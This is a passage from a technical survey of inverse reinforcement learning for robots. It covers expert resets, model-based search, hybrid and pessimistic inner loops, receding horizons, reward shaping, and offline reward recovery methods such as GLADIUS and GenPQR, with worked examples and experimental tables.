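The ideal start states are those that the best achievable policy visits. Nobody knows that policy beforehand, but data from weaker policies that the robot can execute, such as its own attempts, may cover many of the same states. GUITAR adds states from this data to the start states but still learns the reward from the expert alone.

How much this helps depends on coverage. If the best achievable policy spends 10% of its time in some state and the weaker policy spends 2%, the ratio is 5. The coverage coefficient C is the largest such ratio over all states. With n recorded steps from the expert and m from the weaker policy, the finite-data bound improves when

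C × (1 + √(c/(n + m))) < 1 + √(c/n)

where c is a logarithmic measure of the number of policies and rewards. If c = 50 and n = 100, C has to be below 1.7, however much extra data there is. With 10,000 expert steps it has to be below 1.07. That is a demanding condition, but it is sufficient rather than necessary, and extra start states helped in experiments with far more expert data than that.

| Source of misspecification | GUITAR's start states | Seeds | Result |
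|---|---|---|---|
| A wall blocks the expert's route through an ant maze | States from a policy trained on the blocked maze | 10 | GUITAR was the only interactive method to solve the maze |
| Episodes end after 50 steps, before the learner can reach the second corridor | States from the first corridor | 5 | Faster than starting from all expert states |
| Ant and humanoid with different joints and thicker limbs | States from a policy trained on the new body | 5 | Faster than ordinary starts |

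In the third test, the humanoid's right thigh was 50% thicker than the expert's, and some of its joints had shifted ranges. Expert resets were impossible because placing the humanoid in the expert's pose would have meant deforming its body.

These tests support the theory better than they support GUITAR as a practical method. In the blocked maze and on the changed bodies, the extra states came from policies already trained with reinforcement learning for the learner's own maze or body. A user who had such a policy would have little need for IRL. In the blocked maze, the researchers also made the reward depend only on the ant's horizontal position, because otherwise the reward would have penalised the ant for taking the only open route.

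Even among achievable states, some are better starting points than others. In a further experiment on the large ant mazes, starting the learner only in states from demonstrations shorter than 500 steps worked as well as using all the demonstrations, while using only the longer ones failed. The states in the short demonstrations were concentrated closer to the goal.

### What the simulator must allow

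Resetting the simulator to a state the expert visited requires a record of the complete state. For a robot, that means speeds as well as positions, and a video of a person doing the task contains neither in a usable form. A simple way to check a recording is to reset the simulator to several points along the demonstration and replay the expert's actions from each one. In a deterministic simulator, the rest of the demonstration should repeat. If it doesn't, the recording is missing part of the state.

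Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that a learner restricted to a given set of policies can need exponentially many samples, even with a simulator that lets it query any state and action, because it doesn't know which states are worth querying. The expert's demonstrations provide this information.

When resets are unavailable, a user can approximate them by running a cloned policy for a random number of steps before the learner takes over. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues tried this with very little data: 50 expert steps for the ant, 100 for the humanoid and 600 for the one-legged hopper, each less than one full episode. For GUITAR, they added noisier data from the expert, with up to a quarter of its actions replaced by random ones. Starting from the states the cloned policy reached helped more when that policy performed better. On the humanoid, where the cloned policy performed badly, the technique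 did not visibly help.

The main warning sign during training is a difference between returns from expert starts and returns from ordinary starts. In the example with the faulty first step, 49 of the 50 start times would look perfect, so only ordinary starts give a fair test. Plotting the return against the start time also helps. If late starts succeed and early ones fail, the learner has learned the end of the task but not how to reach it, and α is probably too high. If the learner does well from certain expert states but never comes near them in its own episodes, those states may be unreachable, and they are worth removing from the start states.

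Robotics researchers now use chosen start states on a large scale for ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward is given. *DiscoDemo* (2026) works backwards through 20 demonstrations, with about 102 parallel simulations for each. It moves a demonstration's starting point earlier once the learner has succeeded in nine of its last ten attempts from the current one. When it reaches the beginning of half the demonstrations, all the simulations switch to ordinary starts. This resembles MMDP's backward order followed by FILTER's ordinary starts, but it relies on a test of success that IRL usually lacks. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts the learner from a wide variety of task-relevant states, with no schedule for introducing them. It then trains a camera-based policy to copy the learned one and runs the copy on a real robot without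 further training. Resets are therefore useful for physical robots too, if the simulation is accurate enough for the behaviour to transfer.

### Local search inside a learned model

A learned model of the environment offers another way to practise near the expert's behaviour, because a program can start predictions from any state it has observed. Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025), in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, use such a model to correct a cloned policy's mistakes. Their system, SAILOR, chooses each action as follows:

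1. The cloned policy proposes a plan for the next few steps.
2. A planner generates 256 random corrections to the plan and predicts the outcome of each in the learned model.
3. A learned reward scores the predicted states by how much they resemble the expert's, and a value network estimates what comes afterwards.
4. The planner shifts its corrections towards those that scored best and repeats the search a few times.
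5. The robot carries out the first action of the corrected plan, and the process begins again.

The model only has to be accurate near the states that the expert and the learner visit, so SAILOR trains it on a mixture of demonstrations and the robot's own attempts. About 20% of SAILOR's interactions are attempts by the cloned policy before the search begins. SAILOR also occasionally trains the cloned policy to reproduce the planner's corrections, so that the same mistake needs less correction later.

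On 12 simulated manipulation tasks, SAILOR had a higher success rate than a cloned policy trained on the same demonstrations, whatever the number of demonstrations. The cloned policy still did worse with 5 to 10 times as many demonstrations, and its improvement levelled off after about 100 demonstrations. An IRL method that trained the same kind of policy without a model also did worse than SAILOR, even with five times as many interactions. Removing any one of the initial attempts, the mixed training data or the retraining of the cloned policy reduced SAILOR's performance. The experiments didn't include FILTER, so they don't show whether SAILOR would need fewer interactions where expert resets are possible. SAILOR also has to search before every action, which takes computing time that an ordinary policy doesn't need.

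A planner that searches against a learned reward may find actions that score well but achieve nothing. Jain and colleagues tested for this by increasing the number of corrections to eight times the number used in training, and performance didn't drop.

SAILOR searches close to a policy that already works fairly well. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) describes RECON, which searches further away by training a second policy to explore. In the learned model, the explorer's reward depends on whether the main policy could return to expert-like behaviour from the explorer's final state. The two policies then take turns within each real episode. This steers exploration towards mistakes that the learner can recover from, which it would never encounter through expert resets alone.

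## Reducing exploration without resets

Even without expert resets, the demonstrations show which parts of the environment good behaviour visits. The nested algorithm's inner loop doesn't use this information and searches the whole environment for the best response. Ren and colleagues argue that finding the best response is unnecessary, because the learner only has to do as well as the expert, and the expert is often not the best policy for the current reward.

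### Competing with the expert instead of the best response

Let J(π, f) be the expected total reward of policy π under reward f. In round t the outer loop proposes fₜ and the inner loop returns πₜ. The expert-relative regret is the learner's total shortfall over N rounds:

policy regret = Σₜ [J(expert, fₜ) − J(πₜ, fₜ)]

Ren and colleagues require only that the policy search keep this total small, so a round in which the learner beats the expert can make up for one in which it falls short. Swamy and colleagues' MMDP and NRMM rely on the same property but need expert resets to achieve it.

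The outer loop has a regret of its own. It tries to find rewards that separate the expert from the learner. Its regret is the extra separation that the best single reward, chosen in hindsight, would have achieved over the N rounds, divided by H. The theorem is then

gap ≤ policy regret/N + H × reward regret/N

The gap is the expert's return minus the learner's under the true reward, where the learner picks one of the N policies at random at the start of each episode. The proof has four steps:

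1. The learner's gap is the average of the N policies' gaps under the true reward.
2. The true reward is among those the outer loop can propose, so this average is at most the average under whichever single reward makes it largest.
3. By the definition of reward regret, that largest average exceeds the average gap under the rewards actually proposed by at most H × reward regret/N.
4. The average gap under the proposed rewards is policy regret/N.

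Suppose H = 50, N = 1,000, the learner trails the expert by 1 on average, and the reward regret is √1,000, or about 32. Dividing the regret by N gives about 0.032, so the gap is at most about 1 + 50 × 0.032 = 2.6.

The proof doesn't use the best response, so a cloned policy that matched the expert's return under every reward would satisfy the theorem's condition without any reinforcement learning. The theorem therefore allows policy searches that take less computation, but it doesn't provide one. The remaining problem is to find one that still handles states the demonstrations don't cover.

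A small tree shows what the cheaper target saves. It has four leaves, A to D, and the expert always goes to A. Every reward pays 1 at A and something extra at one other leaf. (Ren and colleagues describe the extra as 1, which would make the expert tie for best. Setting it to 2 fits their statement that the expert is never optimal.)

| Round | Rewards proposed | Best response | Its score | Expert's score |
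|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 at A, 2 at B | Go to B | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 at A, 2 at C | Go to C | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 at A, 2 at D | Go to D | 2 | 1 |

After each round, the outer loop moves the extra reward to a leaf the learner did not visit in that round, because that reward favours the expert over the previous policy. The best response therefore goes to a different leaf each round and never visits A. A learner that always goes to A has zero expert-relative regret in every round and does not need to search. If the outer loop took small steps instead, it would eventually spread the extra reward over B, C and D at 2/3 each, and A would become the best leaf. Until then, a learner seeking the best response would have to keep searching the tree.

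### Training on the expert's transitions

Ren and colleagues' model-free method, HyPE (Hybrid Policy Emulation), gives the inner loop both kinds of data:

```
repeat for N rounds:
    take one gradient step on the reward
    repeat M times:
        run the current policy and store its transitions
        draw a batch of stored transitions and demonstrations
        label the whole batch with the current reward
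        update the Q-function, then the policy
```

In the tree with a million leaves, the Q-updates pass the last leaf's reward back along the demonstration's left turns, so the learner can learn to turn left at the root before it has reached that leaf. Unlike SQIL, which mixes the same data under fixed rewards, HyPE relabels old data whenever the reward changes and produces a learned reward.

When the inner loop uses an algorithm called HyQ, the policy's part of the gap is on the order of H²/√M, where M is the number of inner updates per round. If the constant is ignored, keeping this part to 5 at H = 50 takes 250,000 inner updates per round. The guarantee assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy, that the environment's structure is simple in a technical sense, and that the learner's set of Q-functions is Bellman complete, which means that applying the Bellman equation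 to any function in the set gives another function in the set. Nobody can verify these conditions for a neural network on a robot, and the experiments used soft actor-critic instead of HyQ.

HyPER, the model-based method, fits a model of the environment to the same mixture of data, because the model has to be accurate along both the expert's trajectories and the learner's. It trains the policy inside this model, where it can use expert resets without needing them in the real environment. HyPER uses real interaction only to test the policy and improve the model.

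Model error adds 2H²√ε to HyPER's bound, where ε is the average relative entropy between the true and predicted next states. At H = 50, an ε of 0.0001 adds 50, which is half the range of possible returns when rewards lie between −1 and 1. Reducing that to 5 requires an ε of 0.000001.

Ren and colleagues tested HyPE and HyPER on four MuJoCo walking tasks with 64 demonstrations each, adding random actions as in the original FILTER tests. Both methods reached expert performance sooner than FILTER, probably in part because FILTER's inner loop uses the expert's states but not its actions. Their lead over FILTER was larger on the harder tasks. IQ-Learn did worse than cloning on some tasks and was unstable on others.

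HyPER used 150,000 interactions per task, compared with a million for the model-free methods, but it used more computation per interaction. On Ant, its settings specify 30 policy updates per interaction, or 4.5 million in total, while HyPE made about one per interaction. Using more computation to reduce interactions is worthwhile on a physical robot but may not be in a fast simulator.

On the large ant mazes, FILTER and the other interactive baselines scored zero. HyPE did better but fell short of cloning unless Ren and colleagues added expert resets. HyPER needed no real resets to outperform cloning, and it matched cloning with about a tenth of the interaction that HyPE with resets needed. Ren and colleagues also report that FILTER's strongest maze results in the 2023 paper used hybrid training, so those results don't isolate the benefit of resets.

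However, the maze dataset held nearly a million steps, and samples of 10,000 or 25,000 steps included almost no data from parts of the maze. With only five demonstrations on the walking tasks, HyPE was still the fastest of the model-free IRL methods, but HyPER performed poorly, probably because five trajectories are too few to fit a good model.

The idea has since spread to language-model agents. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes InversePRM, which learns a reward for an agent's individual steps from 10,000 expert demonstrations. After two rounds the agent succeeded 86.6% of the time, compared with 73.9% for supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and 91.0% for the expert. The InversePRM agent also beat one that learned by trial and error from the final outcomes of 70,000 attempts.

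### Using the expert's next action

Expert transitions in the buffer don't help much if the learner inaccurately estimates the value of the states they lead to. Soft actor-critic estimates the value of the next state using an action sampled from its current policy. Early in training that action may be bad, so a good expert state can get a low value.

Wu and Choudhury (2024), in *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping*, use the demonstration to fix this. The recording shows what the expert did next, so on expert transitions they compute the next state's value from both actions:

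V(s′) = α log(exp(Q(s′, expert's action)/α) + exp(Q(s′, policy's action)/α))

Here α is the entropy weight. If the expert's action has a Q-value of 10, the policy's action has a Q-value of 4, and α = 1, then V is 10.002, whereas an estimate based only on the policy's action would be about 4. The formula still includes the policy's action in case the Q-value of the expert's action is wrong.

Wu and Choudhury added the two changes to maximum-entropy IRL one at a time and counted the rounds until the learner reached a given share of the expert's return, averaging over five seeds:

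| Task | To 70%: original, with expert transitions, with both changes | To 90%: original, with expert transitions, with both changes |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 126, 83, 7 | over 200, 140, 19 |
| Half-Cheetah | 245, 234, 115 | 331, 299, 180 |
| Walker | 296, 160, 88 | over 438, 207, 98 |
| Ant | 242, 129, 93 | over 284, 165, 121 |

The speedups at 70% range from 2.1 times on Half-Cheetah to 18 times on Hopper. On Half-Cheetah, the expert transitions alone barely helped, and nearly all of the gain came from the new value estimate. Each round uses 5,000 interactions to train the policy and 10,000 to collect data for the reward, so Hopper's 7 rounds took about 105,000 interactions. Including the reward data doesn't change the speedup ratios, but an estimate of how many interactions a robot would need should include it.

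Batches with 25%, 50% or 75% expert data worked about equally well. Batches with only expert data did worse, because without the learner's own transitions nothing lowers the values of bad states.

The new value estimate also distorts Q. When the two actions are equally good, the formula adds α log 2 to their common Q-value. With α = 1 and γ = 0.99, this excess can build up to about 69 along a long demonstration. It draws the learner towards the expert's states, which helps imitation, but Q no longer measures value under the learned reward. When Wu and Choudhury combined the method with one version of f-IRL on Walker, it improved the measure that f-IRL optimises but not the return. The method also needs recorded actions, so it can't learn from video alone.

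### Pessimism about untried actions

HyPE's learner knows that the expert's path is good, but it doesn't know that the other paths are worse. Offline reinforcement learning has the same difficulty, because a solver with a fixed dataset can't check whether an action missing from the data is as good as the Q-function predicts. The usual remedy is pessimism. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a standard form, in which Γ is large where the data is thin:

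Q(s,a) = estimated reward + estimated value of the next state − Γ(s,a)

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that a pessimistic learner can perform nearly as well as any policy that the data covers well, even if the data covers no other policy. Demonstrations cover the expert, so a pessimistic solver can keep regret relative to the expert low.

Wu, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the pessimism has to apply to the Q-values. Suppose the outer loop has already found an ideal reward for the million-leaf tree, high along the expert's path and low everywhere else. The learner has never turned right at the root, and its Q-network predicts a high value for doing so. Low rewards on the right-hand side can't correct that prediction until the learner goes there and receives them, and there are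 524,288 leaves on that side. A pessimistic Q-function gives the untried turn the lowest possible value (−100 if rewards can't fall below −1 and γ = 0.99), so the learner turns left at once.

Their method, HyIRL, runs an offline solver in each round on the demonstrations plus all the data the learner has collected. It then runs the new policy, adds the results to the data, and updates the reward. The learner's own data teaches it to recover from mistakes, which a purely offline method couldn't learn from perfect demonstrations. The table gives the average number of rounds before the learner reached 90% of the expert's return and stayed there for five rounds, over three or four seeds:

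| Inner solver | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Walker | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with expert transitions (no pessimism) | 148 | 92 | 597 | 113 |
| CQL | 99 | 48 | 107 | 52 |
| IQL | 78 | 180 | 6 | 16 |
| AWAC | 141 | 12 | 22 | 16 |
| LB-SAC | 25 | 150 | 34 | 26 |

(IQL is an offline solver called implicit Q-learning and has no connection with IQ-Learn.)

Pessimism usually helped, but two of the four solvers were slower than plain SAC on Half-Cheetah. The tests used about 64 demonstrations per task, which can be enough for cloning alone to match the expert. IQL and AWAC train their policies by copying actions in the data, with more weight on the better ones, so some of their very low figures may be due mostly to cloning.

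Two harder tests provide better evidence. In a small ant maze, HyIRL with CQL reached 97% of the expert's performance, compared with 74% for cloning and 21% for SAC with expert transitions. On Half-Cheetah with a 1% chance of a random action at each step, HyIRL with CQL reached 107%, cloning 78% and SAC with expert transitions 100%. Pessimism therefore made a large difference in the maze, where exploration was hard, but only a small one on Half-Cheetah.

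Solvers that did well on ordinary offline problems tended to do well inside HyIRL, but the correlation was 0.61 over 16 pairs, so it is still worth trying more than one. Pessimism is also risky when the learner can't do what the expert did. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such a learner may need a different route to the same goal, and pessimism discourages it from looking for one.

A penalty on the reward can work if training includes untried actions, because the Bellman equation then carries the penalty into Q. A learned model makes it possible to include such actions. *Efficient Imitation Learning with Conservative World Models* (Kolev, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) trains several models and reduces the reward wherever their predictions disagree. Its method, CMIL, penalizes imagined transitions but not real ones. From camera images and 10 to 20 demonstrations, CMIL came close to expert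 performance on two manipulation tasks in about 250,000 steps. It was the only method tested that learned to rotate two balls in a robot hand. The learned rewards were unreliable without a carefully chosen amount of noise in the classifier's inputs.

*Beyond Conservatism* points out that CMIL's cautious policy rarely visits the uncertain states just beside the expert's path, so its model stays poor where a small slip would take the robot. RECON uses a separate explorer to collect data from those states, for 150 of the 500 steps in a full episode. With the same interaction budget and three seeds, RECON raised success from 41% to 100% in a point maze and from 30% to 70% in closing a tap. It made almost no difference on Hopper or in opening a drawer, where CMIL was already doing well, and success in pressing a handle fell from 75% to 70%. The explorer also adds networks to train, so RECON needs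 fewer interactions but more computation.

### Planning fewer steps ahead

Exploration gets harder as the horizon grows, so another way to reduce it is to shorten the horizon of the inner problem. Xu, Gao and Hsu (2022), in *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, never solve for a whole episode. At each decision their program does the following:

1. It simulates many random control sequences of K steps from the learner's current state.
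2. It gives each sequence an importance weight based on the current reward.
3. It compares the weighted sequences with the next K steps of the demonstrations and updates the reward.
4. It carries out the first control of the weighted average and moves on.

On Hopper, where an episode lasts 1,000 steps, the choice of K mattered a great deal:

| K | Final score | Interactions to settle above 3,000 |
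|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 1,100 | never |
| 20 | 3,072 | under 1 million |
| 100 | 3,083 | over 10 million |

Planning 20 steps ahead worked almost as well as planning 100 and took at most a tenth of the computation, but five steps were too few. Without noise, the method performed about as well as f-IRL on Hopper, Walker and Ant. With strong noise in the controls, it achieved 96% of the expert's return on Hopper, while f-IRL achieved 43%. On a car-racing game played from images, it achieved 40% of the expert's return and f-IRL achieved 9%.

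The theory bounds the distance between the states the learner visits and those the expert visits by H√(ε/2), where ε is the largest mismatch at any one decision. For Hopper, this bound is informative only if ε is below two in a million. Xu and colleagues conclude that the gap in total cost also grows linearly with the horizon, but summing an error of that size over H steps gives a bound that grows with H².

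The simulator must return to the current state for every sampled sequence. This is a weaker requirement than an expert reset, since the learner reached that state by itself, but a physical robot would still need a model to do it. The method also fails when an action's consequences appear more than K steps later. The reward can compensate by being high in states that lead to good outcomes later, but such a reward contains part of the value function and may not suit a planner with a different horizon. Xu and colleagues leave open whether their rewards transfer to other optimisers.

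With few demonstrations, a short horizon can even improve the result. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, bound the learner's loss by two terms. One comes from overfitting and grows with the discount factor used in learning, because a higher discount factor gives the learner more policies to choose from. The other comes from ignoring later rewards and shrinks to zero as the discount factor approaches the true one. An intermediate discount factor can therefore work best.

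In the earlier calculation, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 cuts a solve from 691 sweeps to 69. But the bound is too loose to use for choosing γ. With rewards between 0 and 1, this change adds 90 to the bound, when returns can't exceed 100. The 2023 paper chooses the horizon by cross-validation, which offsets some of the saving because the program has to run IRL for each candidate horizon.

### Reshaping the reward

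Potential shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged but can make it much easier to find. In the million-leaf tree, suppose only the left-most leaf gives a reward of 1, and let the potential of each state be its optimal value. With γ = 1, the shaped reward is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 for a correct turn and 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 for the first wrong turn. Because the shaped reward penalizes a mistake immediately, the learner can learn twenty separate choices instead of searching a million paths.

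Computing that potential, however, requires the optimal values, and knowing them already solves the problem. Cooke, Klyne and colleagues (2023) face this difficulty in *Toward Computationally Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Reward Shaping*. Their potential is halfway between a state's optimal value and the value of its best action when the agent behaves randomly afterwards. On a 5 × 5 grid, a standard deep Q-learning algorithm learned faster with the shaped reward than with the original, averaged over 500 seeds. With a reward from maximum-entropy IRL, it got stuck and never reached the goal. But they had to solve the grid first to obtain the potential, and they say their procedure doesn't yet reduce the computation IRL needs.

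The derivation also has a gap. The potential is chosen to minimise a bound, based on Laidlaw and colleagues' effective horizon, that contains the logarithm of (random value − potential) × (optimal value − potential). If the two values are 2 and 10, the potential is 6 and the product is −4 × 4 = −16, which has no real logarithm. The product is never positive at this potential, so only the faster learning on the grid supports the choice.

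Cooke and colleagues suggest estimating the potential during IRL and updating it along with the reward. A poor estimate wouldn't change which policy is optimal, though it could make that policy slower to find. They didn't test this version in their experiment, and it would help only if it saved more work than estimating the values takes.

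## Recovering a reward from a fixed dataset

An offline method uses only a fixed log. Each entry contains a state, the action the expert took and the next state, but no reward.

An offline method can still have an inner loop. It can fit a model of the environment to the dataset and solve a forward problem in that model for every proposed reward, which takes computation but no further interaction. Other offline methods first estimate the expert's policy or Q-function and then calculate the reward from it, without training a policy for each proposed reward.

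### Keeping the loop inside a learned model

*When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2023) adapts ML-IRL to a fixed dataset. The method first fits a model of the transitions, usually an ensemble, and constructs a penalty U(s,a) that lowers the reward wherever the model is uncertain. It then searches for the reward r that makes the expert's actions most probable, assuming the expert is soft-optimal for r + U in the learned model. As in ML-IRL, each round takes one policy step and one reward step, but all the learner's trajectories come from the learned model.

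The real expert did not live in the model, and this complicates the likelihood. In the original derivation, the discounted value of each next state cancelled against the −V term one step later. Here the policy formula contains the average of V over predicted next states, while the demonstrations contain real ones, so part of each term survives:

L(θ) = surrogate(θ) + E_expert[Σ γᵗ⁺¹ (predicted average of V(s′) − true average of V(s′))]

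The surrogate is the expert's total reward, including U, minus the soft value of the starting state. The algorithm maximises the surrogate and ignores the rest of the log-likelihood. Suppose γ = 0.99, soft values lie between −10 and 10, and the model puts 1% of the probability on the wrong next states. The ignored part can then reach 99 × 10 × 0.02 = 19.8, or about 0.2 per decision. This is a large error, since choosing between two actions at random gives a log-likelihood of −0.69 per decision.

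The ignored part depends only on the model's errors at state-action pairs that the expert visits, so Zeng and colleagues conclude that the transition data need to cover only those pairs. But their guarantee is about how well the learned reward explains an expert who plans in the learned model. It doesn't limit how far that reward can be from the real expert's. For example, if the model wrongly treats a dangerous shortcut as safe, the learned reward has to penalize the shortcut to explain why the expert avoided it.

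The algorithm provably approaches a point with zero gradient, and for linear rewards with enough coverage it approaches the highest likelihood. Zeng and colleagues report better results than earlier offline methods on MuJoCo and on D4RL, a collection of recorded datasets, especially with few demonstrations. Chen and colleagues, who introduced the loop-free method described below, later found less favourable results when they tested how well each learned reward separated good trajectories from bad ones in balanced sets, where guessing would score 50%. The offline ML-IRL reward was right 43% of the time on Push-T, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block into position, and 66% of the time on a robot hand turning a pen.

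### A loop without a policy

Park (2025), in *BiCQL-ML*, drops both the world model and the policy but keeps the alternation. The program repeats two steps:

1. Holding the reward fixed, it trains a Q-function with conservative Q-learning (CQL), the pessimistic solver that also appeared in the HyIRL tests.
2. Holding Q fixed, it trains the reward network to match Q(s,a) − γV(s′) on the expert's transitions.

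Park starts from the goal of making the expert's actions more likely, but with Q fixed that likelihood doesn't depend on the reward, so its gradient is zero. The regression in step 2 takes its place. If step 1 solved the soft Bellman equation exactly, the regression would return the reward it started with. Whatever the reward learns must therefore come from CQL's penalty, which is

α × average of (log Σ exp Q(s,a′) − Q(s,a)) = α × average of −log π(a|s)

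This is the behavioural cloning loss multiplied by α, so the method amounts to cloning with a Bellman equation attached.

Park proves convergence to a unique reward by assuming that each full round brings any two rewards closer together. That assumption fails for the regression if the reward network can add a constant to every reward. Raising every reward by 1 raises every Q-value by 1/(1 − γ) and leaves the penalty unchanged, so the regression returns a reward that is again 1 higher, and two runs that start 1 apart stay 1 apart. Park also concludes that the expert earns the highest possible return under the learned reward. That can't be true of a softmax expert who prefers one action but takes it only 80% of the time.

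In tests on four MuJoCo tasks with 42 seeds, BiCQL-ML beat behavioral cloning, ValueDICE and an adversarial method on three tasks with a single demonstration each. ValueDICE was slightly ahead on Half-Cheetah, and with ten demonstrations it nearly matched BiCQL-ML on Hopper. The comparison doesn't include offline ML-IRL, the method most similar to BiCQL-ML.

### One loss for choices and values

Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, remove the alternation between reward and policy altogether. They use Hotz and Miller's anchor assumption, that in every state the reward of one action b is known. The expert's Q-function then has to meet two conditions. Its softmax must reproduce the expert's choices, and it must satisfy the soft Bellman equation for the anchor action. Kang and colleagues turn these into one loss:

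average of −log π(a|s) + average over anchor actions of (r(s,b) + γE[V(s′)] − Q(s,b))²

The true Q-function minimises both parts at once, so any function that minimises the sum also minimises each part. The sum contains no transition table, but it does contain E[V(s′)], which is an average over possible next states, and the log usually contains only one next state for each entry.

Kang explains that using V at the recorded next state in place of the expected next-state value biases the squared error. The sampled value is right on average, but its variance adds γ² times the variance of V(s′) to the average squared error, and more data doesn't remove this term. An unbiased estimate would need two independent next states from the same state and action, which is why the difficulty is called double sampling.

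The machine-replacement example shows how large an error the extra term can cause. As before, γ = 0.9, replacing is the anchor with a reward of zero, and the expert replaces good machines 10% of the time and worn ones 80% of the time. In the original version, a replacement was always good, so the state after replacing had no variance. Now suppose that half of all replacements arrive worn. The table compares the true solution with the values that minimise the sampled squared error, given unlimited data and a perfect fit to the expert's choices.

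| | True solution | Minimum of the sampled error |
|---|---|---|
| V for a good machine, a worn machine | 13.67, 11.59 | 6.89, 6.29 |
| Average squared sampled error | 0.876 | 0.254 |
| Part due to variance | 0.876 | 0.074 |
| Squared error without the variance | 0 | 0.180 |
| Reward for keeping a good machine | 2.20 | 0.85 |
| Reward for keeping a worn machine | −0.45 | −0.98 |

At the true solution, the discounted value of the next state is either 12.30 or 10.43, and Q is 11.37. Each sample is therefore off by 0.94, although the errors average to zero. The optimiser can lower this loss by making good and worn machines look almost equally valuable, but the true Bellman error is then no longer zero. The resulting rewards are badly wrong, and the fit to the demonstrations does not show it.

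Kang and colleagues' correction trains a second network, ζ(s,a), to predict V(s′) by least squares. Its best prediction is the average of V(s′), here 12.63, so its remaining squared error is the variance of V(s′). Subtracting γ² times that error leaves 0 for the true solution and 0.180 for the false one, so the true solution correctly ranks first.

Their algorithm, GLADIUS, alternates between the two networks:

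```
repeat:
    draw a batch from the log
    take one gradient step on ζ, to predict V(s′)
    take one gradient step on Q, using the corrected loss
reward ← Q(s,a) − γ ζ(s,a)
```

The last line needs no further training, because ζ already estimates the average next value. If transitions are deterministic, the variance is zero and the program doesn't need ζ.

The method still alternates between updating two networks, but neither update requires solving a forward problem. Kang and colleagues prove that the loss satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the gradient can be small only when the loss is near its best attainable value. The bound on the optimisation error in Q is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of steps, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps. The proof requires a network that can adjust its output at each sampled state-action pair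 independently, which takes at least as many parameters as there are such pairs.

### The bus tests

Kang and colleagues tested GLADIUS on a simulated version of Rust's bus problem. Mileage runs from 1 to 20, maintenance costs 1 per unit of mileage, and a new engine costs 5. The table gives the percentage error in the reward, averaged over the states and actions in the expert's data. The nested algorithm and ML-IRL received the true transition probabilities and the correct linear form of the reward. SAmQ is an earlier method that groups similar states.

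| Trajectories of 100 decisions | Nested algorithm | ML-IRL | GLADIUS | SAmQ | IQ-Learn | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.44 | 4.92 | 114 | 81 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 1.55 | 113 | 72 |
| 5,000 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.12 | out of memory | 119 | 46 |

Surprisingly, GLADIUS beat two methods that had much more information. Kang and colleagues attribute this to how the data are distributed, and their estimates from 1,000 trajectories support this explanation. About 71% of the maintenance decisions were at mileage 1, where GLADIUS was almost exactly right and the other two methods were off by about 1%. At mileage 2, GLADIUS was off by 3.3%, while the other two were still off by about 1%.

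The very large errors for IQ-Learn and cloning are weaker evidence against these methods than they seem. Neither method uses the anchor, so each may recover a different reward that fits the demonstrations equally well, which the test counts as an error.

The harder test added irrelevant variables, each a random whole number. The program wasn't told that they were irrelevant. With 1,000 trajectories, GLADIUS's error rose from 1.2% with two extra variables to 6.1% with 20 and 11.4% with 100. This is good evidence that the method scales, since a transition table for 100 such variables would be impossibly large. But it isn't evidence for the theorem, because the training data contained about 80,000 states with two actions each, and a network with two hidden layers of ten units has far fewer than 160,000 parameters.

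### A classifier and a few regressions

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) breaks the problem into standard supervised-learning tasks. It starts from the formula that Cao and colleagues gave for every reward that explains the expert:

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

The remaining task is to choose v. The user supplies a normalisation, which consists of a reference policy μ and a number g(s) for each state, and requires the average reward under μ to equal g(s). An anchor action is the special case where μ always picks that action. Averaging the formula over μ's actions gives

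v(s) = g(s) − Σₐ μ(a|s) log π(a|s) + γE_μ[v(s′)]

This is the Bellman equation for the value of a known policy μ, so it is linear and needs no forward solve. When the anchor's reward is zero, it is the same as Hotz and Miller's equation.

The method, called GenPQR, has three steps:

1. Fit a classifier that predicts the expert's action in each state, and take the logarithm of its probabilities.
2. Start with Q = 0. In each round, fit a new Q(s,a) by regression to log π(a|s) − g(s) + γ × (the μ-average of the last round's Q at s′).
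3. Set r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − (the μ-average of Q at s) + g(s).

(This Q belongs to the reference policy and is not the expert's soft Q-function.)

Step 2 also uses a single recorded next state, but it avoids the double-sampling bias. Each regression holds the previous round's Q fixed, so the optimiser can't reduce the variance by changing the next state's value.

The choice of normalisation matters to anyone who wants to interpret the reward. In the original machine example, where replacements are always good, these two rewards explain the expert equally well:

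| Normalisation | Keep good | Replace good | Keep worn | Replace worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing earns 0 | 3.13 | 0 | 0.49 | 0 |
| The two actions average 0 | 1.18 | −1.18 | −0.53 | 0.53 |

Keeping a worn machine has a positive reward in one row and a negative reward in the other, but neither sign is evidence about the expert.

Users who only want to compare policies in the original environment can skip steps 2 and 3 and use the log of the classifier's probabilities as the reward. When the transitions and discount are fixed, all rewards in the family give the same difference in value between any two policies, because v(s) shifts both values equally. The normalisation matters when the transitions or the discount change, or when someone wants to interpret the individual rewards.

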